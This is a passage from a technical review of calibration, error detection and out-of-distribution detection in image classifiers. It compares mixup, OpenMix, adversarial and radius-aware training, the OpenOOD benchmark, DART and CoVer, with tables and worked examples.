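Cheon and Paik found that miscalibration was worst when large networks had little data, and they argue that the warm-up makes calibration independent of both network size and data size. Their largest training set had 32,000 pictures, fewer than the 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10 training set, and fully connected networks are much less accurate on such pictures than the convolutional networks in common use. The gain from noise contrastive priors vanished once all labels were available, which is a reason for caution, although that method and task were different.

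Many practitioners adapt a network already trained on a large data set instead of starting from random weights. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that this at least halved the RMS calibration error on every image data set tested, compared with training from scratch. The result is consistent with Cheon and Paik's view that the starting point matters, but it also means that a noise warm-up would have to improve on a starting point that is already good. It is also unclear when the warm-up should happen. Pretraining on a very large data set might erase the effect of a warm-up done beforehand, while the random labels in a warm-up done afterwards might damage the features that make the pretrained network useful.

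Pretraining does not always help calibration. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) examined networks that predict properties of atomic systems, trained first on fast, approximate calculations and then on accurate ones. On shifted test data, the pretrained networks ranked their errors better from the first pass through the accurate data, but the calibration of their predicted data noise deteriorated much faster. On one shifted test set, the calibration error reached about 80 within 100 passes, compared with about 14 after 300 passes without pretraining.

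Mixup's advantage in ECE usually disappeared after temperature scaling. Ordinary pretraining fared better, and adding temperature scaling on TinyImageNet lowered its RMS calibration error further, from 4.15% to 3.55%. Cheon and Paik compare the warm-up only with the same network without it, and they present the absence of post-processing as an advantage. Skipping this step is convenient, but fitting one temperature on held-out images takes very little work.

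The two-weight classifier suggests which gains might survive recalibration. Suppose training has brought $w_1$ to 2. Without the warm-up, the classifier's confidence is 0.88 on the familiar input $(1, 0)$ and 0.82 on the unfamiliar $(0, 1)$. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.68, which are still close together. With the warm-up, they are 0.88 and 0.50, and no temperature can produce that separation from the classifier trained without it. If deep networks behave the same way, the OOD gain could survive recalibration even if the ECE gain does not. Testing this would require fitting a temperature for each network on the same held-out pictures, then comparing the networks on unfamiliar photographs that are harder to detect than house numbers.

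## Whether corruption training improves abstention and detection

Recalibration rarely improves the order of the confidence scores, so corruption training would be most valuable if it gave lower scores to errors or to images of new classes. But corruption training also changes how many errors a network makes, and several common measures of abstention combine this change with any change in the order of the scores.

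### Separating accuracy from ranking

The closed form for the AUGRC contains only accuracy and AUROC, so it can be used to calculate how much each contributes. If a training method raises accuracy from 90% to 95% while the AUROC for errors stays at 90%, the AUGRC falls from 1.4% to 0.6%, even though the network's confidence separates errors from correct predictions no better than before.

AUROC alone is no better guide, because correcting easily detected errors lowers it and adding them raises it. Correcting an error without changing any score can only lower the AUGRC, so if accuracy and AUGRC both rise, the order of the scores must have got worse.

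### Mixup and the ranking of errors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, asked whether methods that improve calibration also help a user filter out errors. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup. Mixup lowered the AUROC for detecting errors in all four, by 1.7 to 3.8 points.

They also computed the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the network's accuracy. With a 110-layer ResNet, mixup reduced the lowest possible value from 0.0020 to 0.0017 because the network made fewer errors, but the excess rose by much more, from 0.0079 to 0.0133. Label smoothing raised the excess to 0.0226, which fits the earlier finding that mixup's effect on confidence comes from the softened labels.

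Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower average confidence to match accuracy, but this also lowers confidence in correct answers, bringing it closer to confidence in errors.

The damage from mixup depends on the threshold. The threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers also accepted 45% of the ResNet's errors with ordinary training and 41% with mixup. Since mixup did slightly better at this high coverage, its higher AURC must come from confident errors near the top of the ranking. Mixup might help a system that answers almost every input, but it would hurt one that answers only its most confident cases.

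*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extended the comparison to methods designed for OOD detection and reported that many popular methods of both kinds hinder error detection more than they help it.

### Mixing known pictures with outliers

Outlier exposure improves OOD detection, but it can make a network worse at rejecting its own errors. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 300,000 unrelated pictures as outliers. The FPR95 for unfamiliar pictures fell from 41% to 3%, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the share of errors accepted rose from 30% to 39%. The average confidence of correct answers had fallen closer to that of errors.

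Their own method, OpenMix, adds an extra class for outliers and blends each outlier with a training picture:

$$\check x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \check y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, y_{K+1}$$

A blend of 70% cat picture and 30% unrelated picture has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for the extra class. The blends lie between the known classes and outliers, where ordinary training provides almost no examples and many errors are likely to occur. In use, the network's confidence score is the highest probability it assigns to any known class.

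Both the extra class and the blending of outliers are necessary to improve on ordinary training. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an AURC of 0.0095, and adding only the extra class left it unchanged. Blending outliers without an extra class, with the outlier's share of the target spread evenly over the known classes, raised the AURC to 0.0124. Using both changes lowered it to 0.0063.

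The table compares OpenMix with mixup and its variant RegMixup, again using the 110-layer ResNet. All figures are percentages, and the AUGRC is calculated from the published accuracy and AUROC using the closed-form formula.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3 | 90.1 | 0.69 | 73.3 | 84.9 | 6.5 |
| Mixup | 94.7 | 86.2 | 0.83 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 6.0 |
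| RegMixup | 95.1 | 89.4 | 0.61 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 5.6 |
| OpenMix | 95.0 | 92.1 | 0.50 | 75.8 | 85.8 | 5.5 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup raised both accuracy and the AUGRC, so it worsened the ranking of the scores. RegMixup lowered the AUGRC, but only because it made fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, neither method had a higher AUROC than standard training, although both look useful for abstention.

OpenMix is the only one of the three that improved the ranking on both data sets. If we change the accuracy first and hold the AUROC at its old value, accuracy accounts for about half of OpenMix's improvement in AUGRC on CIFAR-10 and about four fifths on CIFAR-100.

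Using Gaussian noise as the outliers also gave a notable improvement, though real photographs worked better. The benefit extended to corrupted test images. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the average AUROC for detecting errors rose from 73% to 80%.

Ranking can also improve without any change to the training images. In their other paper, Zhu and colleagues look for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. With the same ResNet on CIFAR-10, this method cut the AURC from 0.0095 to 0.0053. Accuracy stayed at about 94.3%, so nearly all of that gain must come from ranking, and it is larger than OpenMix's gain. Combining the two methods lowered the AURC further, to 0.0039, so they seem at least partly complementary.

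### Adversarial training and selective classification

Adversarial training searches for a small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ that raises the network's loss as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. The network then trains on $x + \delta$ with the original label. Engineers use this method to defend against deliberate attacks and judge it mainly by accuracy under attack.

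*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests such networks as selective classifiers. It compares seven training methods under the same training budget, with three random seeds each. Each method is combined with four kinds of picture augmentation: basic, Cutout (which blanks out part of the picture), AutoAugment (a ready-made policy of picture operations) and AugMix. The main results are for CIFAR-10 and WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet with 34 layers. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or eight grey levels. The attacked test pictures come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the corrupted ones come from CIFAR-10-C.

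Plain adversarial training (AT) trains on attacked images with the ordinary label loss. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the clean and attacked predictions differ, and IKL-AT uses a refined form of that penalty. TRADES-EMFF combines several sets of features as evidence for the prediction. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT.

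The table gives results in percent for clean, attacked and corrupted images, all with basic augmentation. The AUROC is again calculated from average accuracy and AUGRC, so differences of a point mean little.

| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1 / 51.6 / 76.1 | 2.8 / 12.3 / 5.6 | 87 / 98 / 85 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3 / 53.6 / 76.0 | 3.0 / 11.6 / 6.0 | 85 / 97 / 83 |
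| TRADES | 84.5 / 52.9 / 75.9 | 3.8 / 12.8 / 6.9 | 80 / 93 / 78 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 / 55.9 / 76.6 | 3.6 / 11.3 / 6.5 | 81 / 94 / 79 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 / 56.2 / 76.7 | 3.5 / 11.3 / 6.4 | 81 / 93 / 79 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 / 50.4 / 76.0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 6.8 | 80 / 93 / 78 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 / 55.4 / 79.9 | 2.2 / 10.7 / 4.6 | 86 / 97 / 84 |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that better accuracy under attack does not reliably bring better selective classification. Their example is that IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP are the most accurate of the six older methods under attack but have comparatively weak AUGRC. The example does not quite hold with basic augmentation, where those two also have the lowest (best) AUGRC under attack among the older methods. The implied AUROC still supports the conclusion, because it shows that both methods rank their errors worse than plain AT does. Their higher accuracy hides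 this weakness in the AUGRC.

On average over all four augmentations, and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT is more accurate than plain AT (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC is slightly worse (8.0% against 7.9%).

Every method ranks its errors better under attack than on clean pictures, probably because attacks succeed most easily where the network was already unsure, so the remaining correct answers are mostly confident ones. Even so, TRADES-AWP with AugMix could answer only 26% of attacked pictures while keeping its error rate at 5%. An ideal ranking at its accuracy of 52% would allow 55%.

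Adding AugMix did little to improve abstention here. Compared with basic augmentation, it lowered AUGRC on corrupted images for TRADES and TRADES-AWP and raised it for the other five methods, in some cases by less than the spread between seeds.

The benchmark includes no network with standard training, so it cannot be used to judge whether adversarial training itself improves abstention. The wide ResNet in the OpenMix experiments allows a rough comparison. With standard training, it had an accuracy of 95.9% and an AUROC of 93.1% on clean CIFAR-10. Those two figures imply an AUGRC of 0.35%, about one eighth of the 2.8% for plain AT. For a system that faces no attackers, adversarial training at this strength looks like a poor way to improve abstention.

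### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT stands for evidential adversarial training. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class, and adding 1 gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad S = \sum_c \alpha_c, \qquad \bar\pi_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}$$

The mean probabilities $\bar\pi_c$ determine the predicted class, and the strength $S$ measures the total evidence. With three classes and evidence of 8, 0 and 0, $\alpha$ is (9, 1, 1) and the first class has a mean probability of 0.82. If $\alpha$ is (90, 10, 10), the mean probabilities are the same but $S$ is ten times as large.

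Training has three parts:

1. On the clean picture, the network lowers $-\log \bar\pi_y$, which is the ordinary cross-entropy of the mean, and pays a further penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes.
2. A search finds the change to the picture, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that shifts the values of $\log\alpha_c$ the most.
3. The loss adds $\beta$ times the divergence between $\log\alpha$ on the clean picture and $\log\alpha$ on the attacked one.

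Because the third part aligns the logarithm of $\alpha$, it controls both the probabilities and the strength $S$. If no $\log\alpha_c$ moves by more than $\rho$, then $S$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each mean probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, the second factor is 1.22. With AugMix, aligning $\alpha$ itself instead of its logarithm raised the AUGRC, averaged over clean and attacked pictures, from 6.7% to 10.3%.

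The abstention score is the entropy of the mean probabilities, $-\sum_c \bar\pi_c \log\bar\pi_c$. It is the same for (9, 1, 1) and (90, 10, 10), so the strength of the evidence affects the decision to abstain only through training.

Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT had a lower AUGRC than TRADES-AWP, the best of the older methods (6.5% against 7.7%), and higher accuracy (71.8% against 70.3%). EV-AT improved both ranking and accuracy over the methods based on TRADES. Under basic augmentation, its gain over plain AT came from accuracy alone, because AT's ranking would give an AUGRC of 2.1% at EV-AT's accuracy on clean images, slightly below EV-AT's 2.2%. The same comparison of rankings favours AT with Cutout and EV-AT with AutoAugment.

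The ablations also indicate that the evidential loss accounts for only part of EV-AT's improvement. EV-AT includes AWP, and removing AWP raised the AUGRC in the AugMix test from 6.7% to 8.2%, compared with 7.9% for plain AT. Replacing the evidential loss on clean images with ordinary cross-entropy raised the AUGRC to 7.9%. Replacing the special attack with an ordinary attack on the classification loss lowered it slightly, to 6.4%, so the special attack did not improve AUGRC in this test.

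### Distance to the decision boundary

An attack can also supply the confidence score. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, measure the robust radius, the smallest change to any pixel that is enough to change the prediction:

$$r(x) = \min\bigl\{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty : \hat y(x+\delta) \ne \hat y(x)\bigr\}$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computing $r$ exactly is intractable for a deep network, so they follow one direction $d$, the one that raises the loss of the predicted class fastest at $x$. Their more careful estimate doubles the step along $d$ until the prediction changes and then narrows the interval by repeated halving. The faster one treats each logit as a straight line along $d$, with value $h_i$ and slope $h_i'$, and computes where the first rival overtakes the predicted class:

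$$r \approx \min_{i\ne\hat y}\ \frac{h_{\hat y} - h_i}{h_i' - h_{\hat y}'}$$

The minimum includes only classes whose logits are gaining on that of the predicted class. If the predicted class's logit leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by 500 per unit of pixel value, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.004, or about one grey level. If the lead shrinks by 2,000 per unit, the radius is 0.001. With two classes, the MSP is 0.88 in both cases. The radius therefore adds information about how steeply the logits change to what the MSP already provides.

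Widening every radius by the same factor would not improve the ranking. In a test with a ResNet-18, adversarial training almost quadrupled the median radius of correct predictions and tripled that of errors, but the AUROC stayed at about 82%. Radius aware training (RAT) therefore treats the two groups differently. To the ordinary cross-entropy it adds

$$L_{\text{RAT}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta) & \text{if the prediction on } x \text{ is right,}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

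The first line pushes correct predictions away from the boundary. The second penalises errors less heavily if a tiny change would correct them, so these errors can stay near the boundary. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level and 31 times smaller than in the benchmark of Sournac and colleagues.

The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, followed by the AURC multiplied by 1,000.

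| Training and score | WRN-28, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MSP | 97.6 / 89.8 / 4.4 | 96.4 / 92.4 / 5.1 | 76.8 / 84.6 / 76.7 | 76.2 / 86.4 / 69.7 |
| Mixup, MSP | 96.8 / 93.4 / 3.1 | 94.5 / 89.9 / 9.2 | 74.9 / 84.8 / 83.9 | not tested |
| OpenMix, MSP | 97.1 / 95.5 / 2.0 | 95.4 / 92.1 / 6.0 | 75.3 / 86.6 / 71.8 | 77.0 / 86.7 / 65.5 |
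| RAT, MSP | 97.6 / 93.7 / 2.4 | 95.7 / 94.1 / 3.8 | 76.4 / 86.9 / 69.2 | 77.3 / 86.8 / 65.0 |
| RAT, radius | 97.6 / 95.9 / 1.6 | 95.7 / 94.8 / 3.6 | 76.4 / 86.4 / 67.7 | 77.3 / 84.7 / 71.9 |

The ResNet-110 results are the best evidence that corruption training improves ranking. Accuracy fell on both CIFAR datasets, but so did the AURC (lower is better), by 29% on CIFAR-10 with the radius as the score. On ImageNet, the radius did worse than the MSP of an ordinary network. RAT with the MSP improved on standard training there, but about 85% of the drop in AUGRC comes from higher accuracy, as calculated from the closed form.

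Yan and Weng also trained their RAT networks with mixup, so it is hard to tell how much the new loss contributed. With the WRN-28, mixup alone raised the AUROC of the MSP from 89.8% to 93.4%, and RAT with mixup reached 93.7%. With the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, however, mixup alone lowered the AUROC, while RAT raised it.

An ablation with the WRN-28 raises a further doubt about RAT's special treatment of errors. With the radius as the score, the AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) was 4.1 for standard training, 1.9 for plain adversarial training and 1.6 for RAT. Plain adversarial training accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement, and the remaining 0.3 is smaller than the spread over three runs. The rule for errors may rarely apply, because a large network ends up classifying nearly all its training pictures correctly. The gain from plain adversarial training also conflicts with the ResNet-18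 test, where it did not help.

The two papers report conflicting results for OpenMix on ResNet-110. Zhu and colleagues found that OpenMix clearly improved on a CIFAR-10 baseline with 94.3% accuracy. Yan and Weng's baseline reached 96.4% accuracy and beat OpenMix in both AUROC and AURC. Their MSP baseline also included a small, tuned adjustment to the test image, which may have helped it. At least some of the reported gains from corruption training therefore depend on how well the baseline network was trained.

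Speed matters because the score is computed for every input. Two graphics cards computed the MSP for 952 images per second, the fast estimate of the radius for 825, and the careful estimate for 60. The fast estimate gave nearly the same AURC as the careful one.

### Detecting new classes

Detecting errors and detecting new classes need separate tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest benchmark for new classes. It covers about 40 methods and reports results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD images. Its larger tests use either all 1,000 ImageNet classes or 200 of them as the known classes.

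The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes in a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. The far-OOD group contains photographs of plants and animals, textures, and a varied web collection. Zhang and colleagues formed the groups by how difficult the images were for existing detectors to identify as OOD, because with so many known classes it is hard to say which new class is "near" in meaning.

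The benchmark's designers class several of the training methods as data augmentation. Besides AugMix and RegMixup, these methods include StyleAugment, which changes a picture's texture and colours; RandAugment, which applies random standard operations; DeepAugment, which passes pictures through distorted image-processing networks; and PixMix, which mixes pictures with patterns such as fractals. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC in percent. The ASH score removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

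| Training | Accuracy, 1,000 classes | MSP | ASH | Accuracy, 200 classes | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 78.2 / 95.7 | 86.4 | 83.3 / 90.1 |
| StyleAugment | 74.7 | 75.8 / 85.7 | 78.2 / 94.9 | 83.4 | 81.0 / 88.4 |
| RandAugment | 76.9 | 76.6 / 85.3 | 79.8 / 95.0 | 86.6 | 83.2 / 90.3 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 77.5 / 86.7 | 82.2 / 96.1 | 87.0 | 83.5 / 90.7 |
| DeepAugment | 76.8 | 76.7 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.9 | 85.0 | 81.4 / 88.8 |
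| PixMix | 77.4 | 76.9 / 85.6 | 78.9 / 92.2 | 85.8 | 82.2 / 90.2 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 77.0 / 86.3 | 78.5 / 95.4 | 87.3 | 84.1 / 90.8 |

AugMix is the only method that improved every result in the table. With the MSP, it gained about 1.5 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD images when all 1,000 classes were known, and much less with 200. With ASH, it gained 4.0 points on near-OOD images but only 0.3 on far-OOD ones. PixMix lost 3.6 points on far-OOD images with ASH. RegMixup did best with the MSP on 200 classes, but with ASH it lowered near-OOD AUROC on those classes from 82.4% to 79.4%. A training method can therefore improve detection with one score and worsen it with another on the same network. The results with 1,000 classes come from a single training run, so gains below one point are weak evidence.

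Accuracy again explains part of the pattern. With 200 classes, ranking the seven methods by accuracy and by near-OOD AUROC of the MSP puts 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order. Pictures from known classes that the network misclassifies tend to have a low MSP, which makes them harder to tell from pictures of new classes. Suppose correctly classified pictures have a higher MSP than new-class pictures 85% of the time, and misclassified ones do 50% of the time. Raising accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% then raises the AUROC by 0.5 points with no other change. AugMix gained three times as much with the MSP, so on these assumptions accuracy accounts for about a third of its gain.

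Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely less on incidental details, such as fine texture, that unfamiliar images may share with a known class. That would explain the rest of the gain, but they did not test this explanation.

Training on real outliers, known as outlier exposure, has a narrower effect. On CIFAR-100, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%. However, one of the near-OOD test sets resembles the training outliers, though their classes do not overlap. With 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points.

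OpenMix, which is designed to detect misclassifications, also helped detect images from new classes. With the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images rose from 92.3% to 96.9%, compared with 98.6% for outlier exposure. One of the six is a resized version of LSUN that Zhang and colleagues left out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

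### When known classes arrive corrupted

A detector of new classes should accept a blurred picture of a cat if cats are a known class. Zhang and colleagues test this with full-spectrum detection, which counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes as in-distribution. On ImageNet with standard training, switching to full-spectrum detection lowered the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD pictures and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD pictures. Most other detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD pictures.

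AugMix and DeepAugment recover only a small part of the loss, though one would expect such methods to help most here because they teach a network to recognize altered pictures. With the MSP, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC to 63.1% and DeepAugment raised it to 63.5%. Accuracy on the same mixture of pictures rose from 54.4% to 57.5% with AugMix and 57.8% with DeepAugment.

The choice of score made more difference. SHE, which compares a picture's latent representation with a stored pattern for the predicted class, rose from 61.2% with standard training to 69.7% with AugMix on near-OOD pictures, but stayed at about 83% on far-OOD pictures. The combined effect on near-OOD pictures is far larger than a three-point rise in accuracy would suggest, so AugMix probably makes the representations more stable under corruption.

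Fog or sensor noise in a real camera affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike, so *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 15 corruptions, at full strength, to both. Its CIFAR-100 network was trained with AugMix, yet the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar objects by maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from 75% on clean images to 62% on corrupted ones. The paper did not test the same network without AugMix, so AugMix may have reduced the drop, but it did not prevent it.

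Detectors that compare a picture with stored training data did worst on ImageNet. One based on the nearest training examples fell from 76% to 38%. A value below 50% means corrupted pictures of new classes looked more like the clean training data than corrupted pictures of known classes did.

Lee and colleagues observed that familiar and unfamiliar pictures often remain separable under corruption, but along a direction that moves with the corruption. Their method, DART, follows this direction as batches of unlabelled pictures arrive:

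1. In the first batch, it splits the pictures into probably known and probably new by their MSP, and averages the latent representations of each group. The two averages are the prototypes, $P_{\text{known}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$.
2. It scores each later picture by its distances to the two prototypes,
$$g(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert z - P_{\text{known}}\rVert}{\lVert z - P_{\text{known}}\rVert + \lVert z - P_{\text{new}}\rVert},$$
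where $z$ is the picture's representation. Distances of 3 and 6 give a score of 0.67.
3. It splits the new batch by these scores, discards outlying pictures and moves each prototype part of the way towards its new group average.
4. From time to time it checks against the MSP whether the two prototypes have changed places, and swaps them if so.

The final score averages $g$ over several layers, because blur mainly disturbs early layers and other corruptions disturb later ones. In one test, Gaussian noise reduced the separation most in the later layers.

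DART leaves the network frozen, so none of its gain comes from improved accuracy. On corrupted ImageNet, DART's average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar pictures was 89%, against 80% for the best existing method and 73% for the MSP. Its FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, was 19%, against 59% for the best existing method. On corrupted CIFAR-100, OODD, which keeps a running store of suspected new-class pictures, had a higher AUROC than DART (84% against 78%), although DART's FPR95 was slightly lower.

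The results behind the ImageNet average varied widely. DART reached 99% against corrupted textures but only 67% against ImageNet-O, photographs chosen because classifiers confuse them with known classes. That was barely above OODD's 66%. The main tests also favour a method with two prototypes, since half of every batch was unfamiliar and came from a single collection. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five collections, the AUROC fell to 68%. Once the prototypes had settled, tracking stayed reliable with as few as 1% unfamiliar pictures, but the method still needs a stream of related inputs and cannot be used on a single picture in isolation.

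## Corrupting the input at test time

DART follows a stream of images. A system with only one image can add blur, noise or a brightness change to copies of it and run the network on each copy. This doesn't change the weights or the predicted class, so engineers can add the test to a classifier already in use. They hope that the network will stay confident about a familiar image but become less confident about an unfamiliar one, where its confidence depended on some accidental detail.

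### The average, the spread and the drop

Write $g(x)$ for the MSP of the original picture and $g(x_1), \dots, g(x_A)$ for the MSPs of its corrupted copies. A detector can average all $A+1$ numbers, compute their standard deviation, or subtract the mean of the copies from $g(x)$ to get the drop. These are invented values for a classifier that knows cats but not meerkats:

| Picture | Original | Corrupted copies | Average | Standard deviation | Drop |
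|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in poor light | 0.80 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Meerkat | 0.80 | 0.62, 0.45, 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Cat in good light | 0.99 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The MSP of the original can't separate the cat in poor light from the meerkat, because both start at 0.80. After corruption, all three scores separate them. The cat in good light starts higher, so its confidence can fall further, and both its drop and its spread exceed the meerkat's. A detector that rejects unstable inputs would reject this cat, even though its average is close to that of the cat in poor light.

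Test-time augmentation variance is the usual form of the spread. It follows the probability of one class, the class $\hat y$ predicted on the original, over copies with random flips, crops or noise:

$$V(x) = \frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A}\bigl(p_{\hat y}(x_a)-\bar p_{\hat y}\bigr)^2, \qquad \bar p_{\hat y} = \frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A}p_{\hat y}(x_a)$$

For weak Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a first-order expansion gives $V(x) \approx \sigma^2\lVert\nabla_x p_{\hat y}(x)\rVert_2^2$. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The variance therefore depends on the steepness of the logits, which the MSP doesn't contain, and on a factor set by the MSP alone, which is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.80 and 0.0099 at 0.99. Because this factor is squared in the variance, an input at 0.99 has a variance about 260 times smaller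 than an equally steep one at 0.80. A very confident error therefore looks stable under weak noise, and can be detected only with a corruption strong enough to move the confidence away from 1.

None of these scores is a calibrated probability. As with an ensemble, averaging class probabilities over copies improves calibration only if the network was already overconfident. The experiments below instead test whether the scores can be used to detect new classes.

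### CoVer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?*, propose the average as a detector and call it CoVer, for confidence average. With corruptions $c_1, \dots, c_A$, the score is

$$S_{\text{CoVer}}(x) = \frac{1}{A+1}\Bigl(g(x) + \sum_{a=1}^{A} g\bigl(c_a(x)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where the MSP $g$ comes from a softmax over the network's class scores $s_i$, each divided by a temperature $\tau$. The corruptions come from a library of 18 types, each at five strengths.

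The formula takes the top probability of each copy before averaging. If one copy is classified as a cat with probability 0.9 and another as a dog with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9, whereas Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's average would give 0.5. CoVer therefore detects only a loss of confidence, not disagreement about the class.

Most of the experiments use CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures to match images with text. Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and a short text that names class $i$, so the detector needs no training on the known classes. The baseline, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies the same softmax to the original picture alone. At the default temperature of 1, its scores are tiny. If the best of 1,000 classes has a similarity of 0.30 and all others have 0.20, the score is 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 that each class would get if all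 were equally similar. The score can still rank pictures, but it can't be read as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent for the CLIP-B/16 model, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes.

| Unfamiliar pictures | MCM | CoVer |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 94.6 / 31.0 | 96.0 / 22.6 |
| SUN (scenes) | 92.6 / 37.6 | 93.4 / 32.9 |
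| Places (scenes) | 89.8 / 44.7 | 90.3 / 40.7 |
| Textures | 86.1 / 57.8 | 90.1 / 43.4 |
| Average | 90.8 / 42.7 | 92.5 / 34.9 |

CoVer improved every row, and the share of unfamiliar pictures mistaken for familiar ones fell by almost eight points on average. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report slightly weaker averages for CoVer with this model, 92.1% and 36.6%. FPR95 fell by 8.6 points on AltCLIP, a related model, but by only 1.0 on CLIP-B/32, which cuts the picture into coarser patches.

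CoVer can also average the scores of other detectors, such as two variants of the activation-pruning method ASH. ASH-B sets the surviving activations to a constant, and on a ResNet-50 CoVer cut its FPR95 from 39.0% to 26.5%. ASH-S rescales the surviving activations, and its FPR95 fell only from 22.7% to 21.8%. On textures, the FPR95 of ASH-S rose from 11.9% to 13.9%. Corruption seems to supply some of the information that a better score already extracts from the original image.

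The gain nearly disappears when the new classes resemble the known ones. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP on small subsets of ImageNet with closely related classes, such as dogs against wolves, and on water birds against pictures of boats or other objects with the same watery background. Across five such tests, the AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points and fell in three. The FPR95 improved in all five, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, so CoVer helps a little at that threshold but does not improve the ranking as a whole.

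### Fine detail or regression to the mean

Zhang and colleagues explain CoVer by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform splits a picture into slow changes in brightness, which carry outlines and large shapes, and rapid changes, which carry fine texture. They argue that the network is confident about a familiar object because of its shape, which survives mild corruption. They attribute high confidence on an unfamiliar picture to fine detail that happens to activate the network but is lost under corruption. They call the resulting drop in confidence "confidence mutation". As evidence, they compare pictures with similar original scores and find that the unfamiliar ones' scores fall more. They also show, for some examples, which frequencies carry the relevant features.

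Blur fits the frequency account well, because it removes fine detail and leaves large shapes. One mildly blurred copy cut the FPR95 from 42.7% to 37.6%. But the best single copy in their tests had reduced contrast (35.3%), and their illustrations of the frequency account also use reduced contrast. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average, which shrinks coarse and fine differences by the same factor. Changing brightness, which they selected for ASH, does not target fine detail either.

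A purely statistical effect, regression to the mean, would also produce the pattern. Suppose familiar pictures have a mean score of 0.9 and unfamiliar ones 0.5, and a picture that is scored again keeps half of its original distance from its group mean. If a familiar and an unfamiliar picture both score 0.8 at first, the familiar one is 0.1 below its group mean and should score about 0.85 the second time, while the unfamiliar one is 0.3 above its mean and should score about 0.65. The second score would separate them even if frequency played no role, and any general loss of confidence under corruption would lower both scores equally.

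This regression to the mean explains why a copy that is almost useless alone can still be useful in an average. At the lowest contrast setting, the corrupted picture alone gave an AUROC of 74.2% and an FPR95 of 88.6%, far worse than the original. Averaged with the original, it gave 91.8% and 37.0%. Testing flipped or slightly shifted copies, which preserve fine detail, could distinguish the two explanations. If those copies helped as much as blurred ones, the frequency explanation would be unnecessary.

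### Which corruption, and how strong

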